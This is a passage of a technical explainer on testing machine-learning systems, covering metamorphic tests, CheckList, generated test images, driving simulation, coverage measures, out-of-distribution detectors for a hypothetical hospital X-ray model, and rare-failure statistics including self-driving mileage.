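Here f is the model, x₁ the original input and x₂ the altered one. Whenever the inputs have the first relation, the outputs should have the second. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the answers should be the same. The second relation can also be an inequality. For example, drawing a tumour onto an X-ray of clear lungs should not lower the model's score.

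A relation that holds for one task can fail for another. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, which is a real and rare abnormality. In sentiment classification, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a model calls a text positive or negative. But Cho and colleagues note that changing "great" to "superb" may raise a score for how positive the text is.

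One study collected 191 metamorphic relations, which are rules for how a model's output should respond to a change in its input, from earlier papers. It implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks included answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On average, 18% of tests violated the relation, and the averages for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

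Because the datasets had labels, Cho and colleagues could also check which errors the method missed. The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, but only about a quarter of these violated the relation. In the rest, the model usually made a similar mistake on both inputs. Another 11% of tests violated the relation although the original answer was right. These would have passed ordinary testing, because the altered inputs had no labels.

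They then checked 967 violations by hand and found that 62% were real failures. Most of the false alarms came from how the inputs were altered. One relation required the answer to stay the same when words were misspelled, but the misspelling could turn "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. For example, the program treated "son" and "successor" as contradictory answers to how Charles II was related to Charles I.

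The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so the 18% violation rate is weak evidence about current ones. The false alarms matter more for a test plan today. They come mainly from the test, so they take up a larger share of testers' time as models improve. Suppose 100 tests give 18 violations, of which 11 are real failures and 7 are false alarms. A better model with a tenth as many real failures would still produce the 7 false alarms, so only about 1 violation in 8 would be real.

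### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned these ideas into a method called CheckList for testing language models. Testers draw a grid. The rows list things the model needs to handle, such as negation, names, typing errors and the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses short, simple examples with known answers. "I didn't love the food" is negative.
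- An invariance test changes something that should not matter. If a complaint about an airline mentions Denver instead of San Jose, it is still a complaint.
- A directional expectation test changes something that should move the output one way. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make it more positive.

The last two kinds of test are metamorphic. For the first kind, testers write a sentence template and lists of words to fill its gaps, so one template can produce hundreds of sentences with known labels. For example, a hospital testing software that reads radiology reports could fill in "No evidence of [finding]" from a list of 50 findings. The software should label each sentence normal for the finding it names.

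In November 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues tested the services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold for judging whether a text is positive or negative. Switching place names changed 20.8% of Google's results and 14.8% of Amazon's. The worst failures involved negation at the end of a sentence, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Microsoft's and Amazon's services got every such sentence wrong, and Google's got 90.4% wrong. These results are old, and today's large language models have little trouble with sentences this simple.

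The more lasting result is that a model can do well on a benchmark and much worse on a targeted test. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation. When Ribeiro and colleagues put a neutral phrase between the negation and the positive word, the models failed on 74.0% and 30.2% of the new sentences.

CheckList also helped people who already tested carefully. Microsoft's team spent about five hours with it, thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many faults it had not known about. In another experiment, 18 people with experience of language models each had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. The six who had no help found an average of 2.2 faults that they considered worth fixing, the six who had the list of capabilities found 5.5, and the six who had both the list and the tool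 for filling in patterns found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the improvement seems to have come from the list, which any team can write without special software.

### Corrupted and generated images

For images, testers usually start with labelled examples and add noise, blur, a dark patch or more light, typically at several strengths. They keep the original label as the expected answer. Guérin and colleagues ran a test of this kind with brightened images. For X-rays, it makes sense to copy faults that scanners and patients cause, such as grain from a low dose or blur from a patient breathing in.

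Many research tools search for the smallest change to an input that makes the model fail, and the result often looks unchanged to a person. Riccio and Tonella consider such images more relevant to security testing, because little in ordinary use besides a faulty camera would produce them.

Other tools use generative models, which learn to turn a short list of numbers into an image. These tools adjust the numbers until the classifier under test misclassifies the resulting image. This process doesn't guarantee that the image still shows what it is supposed to show.

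Riccio and Tonella measured how often this goes wrong. Each of their five tools produced 100 images meant to show a handwritten 5 and 100 meant to show a 5 on a house number. The classifier had answered something other than "5" for every image. Two people from a pool of 220 then said what they saw in each one. They recognised a digit in 96% of the handwritten images and 81% of the house numbers on which they agreed. But only 38% of the recognisable house numbers still showed a 5. For one tool, Sinvad, 90% of the house numbers were recognisable but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so the classifier was right not to answer "5" for the other 91%.

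A program can filter out some bad images, but the available filters check whether an image resembles the training data. They agreed with people 78% of the time. One image-generating tool often gave handwritten digits a grey background instead of a black one. People recognised 81% of its images, but the filters accepted only 35%. This is a problem for edge-case tests because the filters remove unusual images that people can still read.

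*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) repeated the exercise with newer generators and 364 people. The table shows its results for small changes made by a diffusion model, the type of model behind many current image generators.

| Intended content | Misclassified images | Both people called it valid | Also showed the intended content |
|---|---|---|---|
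| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| Small photos of animals and vehicles | 78 | 47 | 29 |
| Teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 |
| Pizza | 71 | 70 | 65 |
| Total | 345 | 242 | 154 |

Only 45% of the apparent failures were real. Larger changes didn't have a consistent effect. For house numbers, they raised the number of misclassified images from 66 to 95 but cut the real failures from 15 to 4. For animals and vehicles, they raised the real failures from 29 to 37.

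These generators are several years old, and newer ones make more realistic images, which improves validity more than label accuracy. If the hospital asks for an X-ray of a small collapsed lung, a realistic image of healthy lungs is worse than an obvious fake, because nobody will throw it out. A radiologist still has to read every generated image, so the hospital saves the effort of finding rare cases but not of labelling them.

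### Searching for failures in simulation

A driving system affects what it sees next, so a simulator can test it more fully than a fixed set of images can. Testers describe a scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but leave open when the pedestrian starts, how fast they walk and how dark it is. A program runs the scenario, measures how close the car came to the pedestrian, and tries new values, favouring those that brought the two closer. It stops when the car breaks a rule, such as keeping at least a metre away.

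*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out that users generally choose which parameters the search will vary without drawing on crash records. The search can then find only failures that depend on those parameters. Estimating how often those failures would happen on the road requires a different method, importance sampling.

A real car may not fail in the same way as a simulated one. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes recreating two simulated failures on a test track. The car behaved unsafely in five of eight runs and hit the test pedestrian in one. This agrees fairly well with the simulation, but other results differed more. In one test, the car kept 5.85 metres away in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the track. In another, the smallest distance varied between 3 and 14 metres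 across track runs.

The most informative comparison is by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025). In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, they drove a model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a matching simulation. They also tried two mixtures of real and simulated testing. In one, the model car received simulated sensor data, and in the other, software inserted virtual objects into its real sensor data. They tested two driving systems. One computed steering directly from camera images, while the other, a modular system, located obstacles with a depth sensor and then planned a path. The table shows failed runs in the cases where the test methods disagreed.

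| System and track | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car and sensors, virtual objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulation produced false failures in the first row and missed real ones in the other two. When the researchers gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight real runs. Its failures therefore came from the sensing, which the simulation had made too easy. The numbers are small and the tests used a toy car rather than a road vehicle, but the results suggest working on realistic sensor data before realistic vehicle movement.

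Testers have two cheaper ways to check a simulated failure. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) accepts a failure only if it happens in three different simulators. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) searches real recordings for scenes that match the simulated one and checks whether the system fails on those too. Both methods can remove false alarms, but neither starts from scenarios that the system passed in simulation. To find failures like those in the last two rows, a team must also run some of those scenarios on the track.

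Research on the gap between simulation and reality has grown quickly, but it hasn't settled how far to trust a pass in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies, 76% of which tried to narrow the gap, often by making scenes or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 of the 235 reported more than one family of measures, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour. More realistic camera images alone don't show that a system would pass or fail the same tests in simulation and in reality.

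### Measuring what the tests have covered

With so many ways to produce inputs, testers need some idea of when they have enough variety. In ordinary software they often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. This is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost any image runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons, the small computing units that make up the network:

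neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input ÷ all neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that test inputs push above a threshold t, which the tester chooses. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give an example in which one input pushes four of six neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75, so coverage is 67% at the first threshold and 17% at the second. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) sets out the rationale for using coverage, which is the hope that rarely active neurons are where unusual inputs cause errors.

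Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage helps find failures, using 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images on eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. They altered the images to make the networks fail and, in some suites, also to raise coverage. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of failures found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative link in 44 of 64 results.

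The failures in the study came from small deliberate alterations, so it doesn't settle whether coverage helps find natural edge cases such as children's X-rays. The researchers don't call coverage useless, but they warn against generating tests to increase it. Other work supports the warning. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier successes came from the search for damaging alterations rather than from coverage. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yan and colleagues retrained models on tests that raised coverage and found that the models did not improve accordingly.

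Defenders of neuron coverage have responded with better measures. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed one called NLC, which considers the neurons of a layer together, and argued that it alone met eight design requirements. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that NLC is not a coverage measure, because its value has no upper limit and so can't show what share of anything the tests have covered. The paper finds no such flaw in the other measures, but this doesn't show that they find more failures. Researchers are now trying neuron coverage on large language models, where the amount of computation is a further obstacle. For one early measure reviewed in *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the computation grows with the square of the number of neurons.

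Counting conditions is more useful for a test plan than counting active neurons, because a radiologist cannot tell from an inactive neuron which images are missing. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible pairs or triples of settings that appear in a test set. The hospital could record the five factors for each of 1,000 archived images and might find that they contain 130 of the 160 possible pairs. Covering the other 30 would not guarantee that the tests find more failures, but the hospital would know which images to look for, such as one of a patient with a pacemaker taken on the second portable scanner.

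## Testing a detector of unusual inputs

A hospital can use the images it collects for testing its model to test its detector of unusual images too. In the hypothetical hospital, the detector checks each X-ray before the model's score reaches the worklist. If it flags an image, the software withholds the score and a radiologist reads the image in order of arrival. Testing the detector requires a set of normal images, a set of unusual ones and a definition of success, which researchers disagree about.

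### From an image to a score

A detector reduces an input x to one number, S(x), and compares it with a threshold λ. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, write the rule this way:

flag x if S(x) ≥ λ; otherwise accept it

A higher score here means a more unusual input, although many papers reverse the sign. Most detectors compute the score from values inside a finished model, so nobody has to retrain it. One source is the model's features, e(x), a list of numbers from its next-to-last layer. The last layer turns the features into one raw number per class, called a logit and written z_c(x) for class c. The model then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

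p_c(x) = exp(z_c(x)) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

Four common scores use these values.

- **Highest class probability:** S(x) = −max_c p_c(x). The score is high when no class clearly wins.
- **Energy:** S(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c(x)). The score is high when all the logits are low.
- **Mahalanobis distance:** S(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c). Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c in the training data, and C is a matrix of how much the features vary, separately and together. The formula gives the squared distance to the nearest class average.
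- **Nearest-neighbour distance:** S(x) = ‖e(x) − e(x₍ₖ₎)‖, where x₍ₖ₎ is the training input whose features are kth closest to those of x.

Suppose the X-ray model has two classes, urgent and not urgent, and produces logits of 4 and 1 for one image and 1 and −2 for another. The highest class probability is 95% for both images because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energy scores are −4.05 and −1.05, so only energy marks the second image as more unusual. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a value 3 away from the average adds 9 to the score for the first feature but only 1 for the second.

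### Thresholds and measures

To set the threshold, the hospital can run the detector on 1,000 images of adults, none used in training, and choose λ so that 50 of them are flagged. The false-alarm rate on similar images should then be about 5%. This method needs no anomalies, whereas setting a threshold to catch a certain share of anomalies requires examples of them, and that threshold may not catch the same share of other kinds of anomaly.

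The final test needs images that were not used to tune the detector. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier researchers often tuned their detectors on the test images, which inflated the results. *OpenOOD v1.5* sets aside anomalies for tuning, from classes that do not appear among the test anomalies.

As the threshold falls, the detector catches more anomalies but also flags more normal inputs. The ROC curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged, and the area under it (AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. AUROC equals the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

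Another measure, FPR@95, describes a detector's performance at a single threshold. Zhang and colleagues define it as the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. But Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) use the same name in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* for the share of anomalies that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs.

The two definitions of FPR@95 can give very different results. Suppose 90% of anomalies score above every normal image, while the other 10%, the hard ones, score just like normal images. The AUROC is 0.95. To catch 95% of all anomalies, the detector must catch half of the hard ones, and that threshold also flags half of the normal images, so FPR@95 is 50% by the first definition. By the second, it is 9.5%, because the detector misses 95% of the hard anomalies. A test plan should therefore state which rate it means.

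### False alarms when anomalies are rare

Suppose the hospital's detector catches 95% of the 10 children's X-rays a day and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,990 images.

- Real alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 a day
- False alarms: 0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5 a day
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 509 = 1.9%

This detector would look excellent on a benchmark. Its AUROC is 0.99 if the scores of children's and adults' images follow bell curves of equal width. But AUROC and FPR@95 don't depend on how common anomalies are, so they don't show that 98% of the alarms are false.

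For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%. The hospital could raise the threshold that far and get 10 false alarms a day, but with the same bell curves the detector would then catch only 58% of the children's images. Real detectors can do much worse at strict thresholds. In *TERMon* (2026), a detector for a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles caught only 4.9% of pictures of house numbers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. (Weak signals from single inputs may still add up to a useful one for a monitor that follows the whole stream.)

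Whether 500 false alarms a day are acceptable depends on what happens to the images the detector flags. If a technician spends 30 seconds on each, they take about four hours. If the software withholds the score instead, some sick adults lose their place at the front of the queue. With 200 sick adults a day, 95% of whom the model would have flagged, the false alarms would delay about 9.5 of them, about as many as the 9.5 children's images the detector would stop from getting a score.

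### How benchmarks choose their anomalies

Researchers usually take a model trained on one set of images and use other sets, with different classes, as anomalies. For a model trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues use pictures of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near anomalies. Their far anomalies include handwritten digits, textures and landscapes. Similarity is harder to judge for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. There, they called a set near if detectors did badly on it, so its near anomalies are harder to detect partly by definition.

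The anomalies also need cleaning, because some may overlap with classes the model already knows. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one set and 1,305 from another for this reason. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) warns about a related mistake, relabeling one of the model's training classes as an anomaly. The data used to fit the detector then already include that class as normal, so the result can reflect this leak instead of the detector's quality.

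Images from another source can make the test too easy. If the hospital used children's X-rays from a different hospital, the detector might react to the different scanners and not to the children. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for anomalies in ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 images and failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Two people examined each of these, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found that 962 showed a known class and 980 were too ambiguous to use. The remaining 655 became the benchmark. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

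### Near anomalies and new anomalies

Near anomalies are hard to detect because training may not require the model to learn what sets them apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a model trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the model to tell cats from dogs. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) similarly attributes the difficulty to near anomalies activating the same class-specific features as normal inputs. A model trained to detect pneumonia in adults could likewise learn no features for the growing bones that mark an X-ray as a child's.

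Zhang and colleagues' results show the gap between near and far anomalies and how much the best method depends on the data. The table gives AUROC in percent. ASH removes some of the model's internal values and rescales others before computing a score.

| Method | Ten classes, near | Ten classes, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
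| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on the ten-class data. One reason for such reversals is that different features reveal different anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* selected the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from one set of anomalies. With these, Mahalanobis distance worked better on that set but worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Nobody could have known which features to keep without examples of the anomalies.

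A detector's performance also depends on how the model was trained. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 models that shared an architecture and training images but differed in how they were trained. The type of anomaly explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of model and detector explained another 21%. Several of the best detectors worked well mainly on models trained with the standard method, which their developers had probably used for testing. If the hospital retrains its X-ray model, it should test the detector again, even if the detector's code hasn't changed.

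Newer methods have improved results on far anomalies more than on near ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on a strong image classifier. With 95% of normal images accepted, the best detector for each set of anomalies accepted 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of NINCO (a widely used set of near anomalies), and 65.0% of their own set. The lowest rate on their set with any of eight classifiers was 64.4%. Mahalanobis distance did badly on ImageNet in 2023, but most of the best results now use it, after researchers began scaling all feature lists to the same length or correcting for variation common to all classes.

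These 655 images are unusually hard, since ImageNet's own checkers had mistaken them for known classes. But they are a better guide to children's X-rays than the plants, because the children's images come from the same scanners as the adults' and look much like them. A detector that accepted 65% of the children's X-rays would catch 3.5 of the ten each day and raise 500 false alarms. Detectors can also do poorly on data other than photographs. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict the properties of materials, in 264 settings. Distance methods did best, but even when the best one was chosen for each setting, their average AUROC was only 0.553.

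Detectors can catch many more anomalies when the anomalies are known in advance. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match images with written names. They gave these models extra names for things outside the 1,000 classes and flagged images that matched the extra names better than the class names. The best model still accepted 51% of the anomalies when the extra names were close relatives of each class suggested by a language model, but only 6% when they were the anomalies' actual names.

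The same applies to training a model with an extra class for "anything else". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a model trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The model correctly put bottles and cans into the extra class, but not hamsters and mice. The hospital already has children's X-rays in its archive, so an age check or a classifier trained to recognise them is a better choice than a general detector. The general detector is for anomalies that nobody has thought of, such as the new heart-monitor patch, and a good result on children's images is weak evidence that it will catch such anomalies.

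### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong predictions

Guérin and colleagues argue that a detector should be judged by how well it stops wrong predictions, not by how well it catches unfamiliar inputs, the measure used so far. Testers should therefore count how many wrong predictions it stops and how many correct ones it rejects. They can do this with any labelled test set by running the model and comparing its predictions with the labels.

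Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, one that flagged every unusual image and no others, to see how well it would catch a model's errors. They combined three image datasets with nine kinds of unusual images each: three sets of new classes, three alterations (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three deliberate attacks. Using two networks for each combination gave 54 scenarios. Even with new classes, where the model is always wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in the median case. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct predictions.

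The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. With equal numbers of normal and new-class images, a model that is right on 93.7% of the normal ones makes only 6% of its errors on them. In the earlier hospital example, the perfect detector of children's X-rays missed at least 98% of the errors. The argument is therefore stronger for rare anomalies than the experiment suggests.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the one that caught the largest share of errors was not the one that caught the largest share of unfamiliar inputs. In a clearer example from Krumpl and colleagues, the highest class probability separated right from wrong predictions on normal images with an AUROC of 85%. GRAM, which checks whether the model's internal features vary together as they did in training, scored 50%, which is chance level. Yet GRAM separated anomalies from normal images with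 an AUROC of about 90%, whether or not the model had classified the normal images correctly. The highest class probability scored 91% on this task when the normal images were correctly classified, but 68% when they were misclassified.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* treats that fall as a defect. Many ImageNet photographs are normal inputs but show objects from several classes, so the model is unsure how to label them. Detectors based on the model's uncertainty often confuse these photographs with anomalies, separating the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Flagging such a photograph is a false alarm if the detector is meant to find unfamiliar inputs, but it may well be a success if the detector is meant to find wrong predictions. Both papers object to how people use current detectors, but they differ on whether to change the score or the test.

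Changing the score is difficult. Training a model of normal inputs and flagging those with a low probability, p(x), is not enough, because by Bayes' rule the probability that x is an anomaly depends on the ratio p(x given anomaly) ÷ p(x). Suppose normal values centre on 0 and anomalies on 2, with the same spread. A perfect model of the normal values assigns −1 and +1 the same probability, even though +1 is far more likely to be an anomaly. The paper recommends methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution, but these require some assumption about what anomalies look like.

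Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still worthwhile. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that autonomous systems must notice when they leave their intended operating domain and adapt safely. Outside that domain, the developer has no test results to support the model's answers, even if some are right. The hospital requires children's images to go to a person without a score, even when the model would have scored them correctly. A test that counted only wrong predictions would reward a detector for letting those correctly scored images through.

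### Predicting missed people

Detectors meant to catch wrong predictions can also be trained on examples of failure. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes such a detector for YOLOv8, a model that finds people and other objects in photographs. The researchers labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed anyone in it. They then trained a second network to compare YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and to reject an image when the two sets of features differed too much. They set the rejection threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on held-out photographs.

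YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in ordinary test images and 84.5% of those in images that the new method accepted. Three detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised the 64.3% only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Their AUROC for telling safe images from unsafe ones was 52% to 54%, compared with 93% for the new method. Part of this advantage comes from the labels, since the three detectors learned only from safe images. But a simpler network trained on the same labels reached only 69.1%, so the comparison between the two models' features also seems to matter.

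The advantage was much smaller on unfamiliar images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the same threshold to cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather. On average, YOLOv8 found 29.1% of the people across all these images. It found 34.2% of the people in the images the new method accepted, so it still missed about two-thirds of them. With nearest-neighbour distance, it found 32.8% of the people in the accepted images, and that method did better than the new one on sketches and handmade figures. A method can raise this percentage by rejecting more of the difficult images, so a test plan should also report the share of images rejected.

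### Comparing detectors by harm

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to compare detectors with different targets. The method measures the harm that a detector prevents (safety gain), the harm that remains (residual hazard) and the useful work that the detector blocks (availability cost). Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total harm from the model without a detector. The tester has to state how bad each kind of error is, instead of counting all errors equally.

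Suppose the hospital has two detectors and the model gets all ten children's images wrong. The detector of unfamiliar images is the one from the earlier calculation, and it flags 5% of adults' images whether the model is right or wrong. The detector of wrong predictions has scores that follow bell curves and an AUROC of 85% on adults' images, the same AUROC that Krumpl and colleagues found for the highest class probability. It flags children's images no more often than adults' images that the model scores correctly.

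| Detector | Adults' errors stopped a day | Children's images stopped a day | Correct adult results withheld a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 24.5 | 9.5 | 475 |
| Wrong predictions | 207 | 0.5 | 475 |

If all errors are equally bad, the detector of wrong predictions is far better, because it stops about 208 errors a day, compared with 34 for the detector of unusual inputs. The detector of unusual inputs is better only if scoring a child's image is more than about 20 times as bad as an average error on an adult's. But an age check could stop most of the children's images with little downside, and the hospital could then choose its detector based on the adults' images.

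The hospital would still need to test that detector on unusual images of adults. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) also judge detectors by the errors they catch. They recommend testing every kind of threat that the hazard analysis identifies, because a detector may catch errors well under one and badly under another. The hospital would therefore need to measure the X-ray detector's results separately for inverted greyscale, portable scanners and tubes across the chest, all at the threshold it intends to use.

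## How many tests are enough when failures are rare

Suppose a hospital tests its X-ray model on 3,000 images drawn at random from its traffic and finds no serious failures, meaning errors that could kill a patient, such as an unflagged collapsed lung. The model still makes lesser mistakes on about 5% of images. Serious failures may never happen, or they may be too rare to have turned up in 3,000 images. A short calculation gives the highest serious failure rate consistent with this result.

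### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a random image causes a serious failure. If the images are independent of one another, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean test unlikely, and testers usually rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

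For 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1%, which still allows up to 10 serious failures a day at 10,000 images a day. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, or all of the hospital's traffic for 300 days. If two radiologists each spent a minute on every image, labeling would take them 100,000 hours in total.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate is above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests will find no failures. The probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.1% is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the hospital believed about the model before the test.

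The rule applies separately to each row of the test plan. One row requires that no child's image in the test gets a score. If testers try 60 children's images and none gets a score, the system may still score up to 5% of children's images, or about 180 a year. If they try 300 and none gets a score, the limit falls to 1%, or about 36 a year. Both tests meet the same pass criterion, so the plan also needs to state the number of images.

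A test that allows no failures will also reject many good models. Another row of the plan allows the model to miss at most 5% of patients with a collapsed lung on a portable scanner's image. Testing 59 such patients without a miss would show this, but a model that really misses only 2% would pass that test just 30% of the time. Allowing a few misses in a larger test gives such a model a better chance of passing.

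| Misses allowed | Patients needed to show a miss rate of at most 5% | Chance that a model with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |
| 9 | 311 | 90% |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. If they begin with 59 patients and add more after each miss until the model passes, a bad model gets several chances to pass by luck.

The tests must also be independent and resemble the inputs the model will get in use. Three images from each of 1,000 patients provide less evidence than 3,000 images from different patients. If the model always gets all three of a patient's images right or all three wrong, the 3,000 images count as 1,000 tests and the limit is 0.3%. If a repaired model passes the old images, the repair worked on those images, but the developers have now seen them, so calculating a new limit requires new images.

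### Test mileage for self-driving cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), where Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence.

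| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row applies the rule of three. The third row requires far more miles because the test must distinguish two similar death rates. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99. In a smaller test, a difference of that proportion could easily arise by chance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11.3 billion. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers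 could not "drive their way to safety" before release.

Ten years later, one operator has reached the first of these distances. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese news item from October, reports that the head of Waymo's parent company gave a total of over 300 million autonomous miles.

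That is still not 275 million miles without a death. The Arizona news report *Data* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car. The death rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of who was at fault, so a fair comparison should probably count this one. Counting it raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million. At the 4 million miles a week Waymo reported earlier in 2026, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

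The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common and the difference from human drivers is large. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities, leaving freeways out of the human figures. Its percentages imply that its cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 180 crashes with any injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. But Waymo drove these miles while already running a public taxi service, so the results could not have informed the decision to start it, which is the decision Kalra and Paddock were writing about.

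### Why many rare conditions are worse than one

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the total failure rate but doesn't show how many causes the failures have, which matters a lot once testers start fixing what they find. Koopman (2018) compares two self-driving cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Each car drives a billion test miles, so testers record about 1,000 surprises for each.

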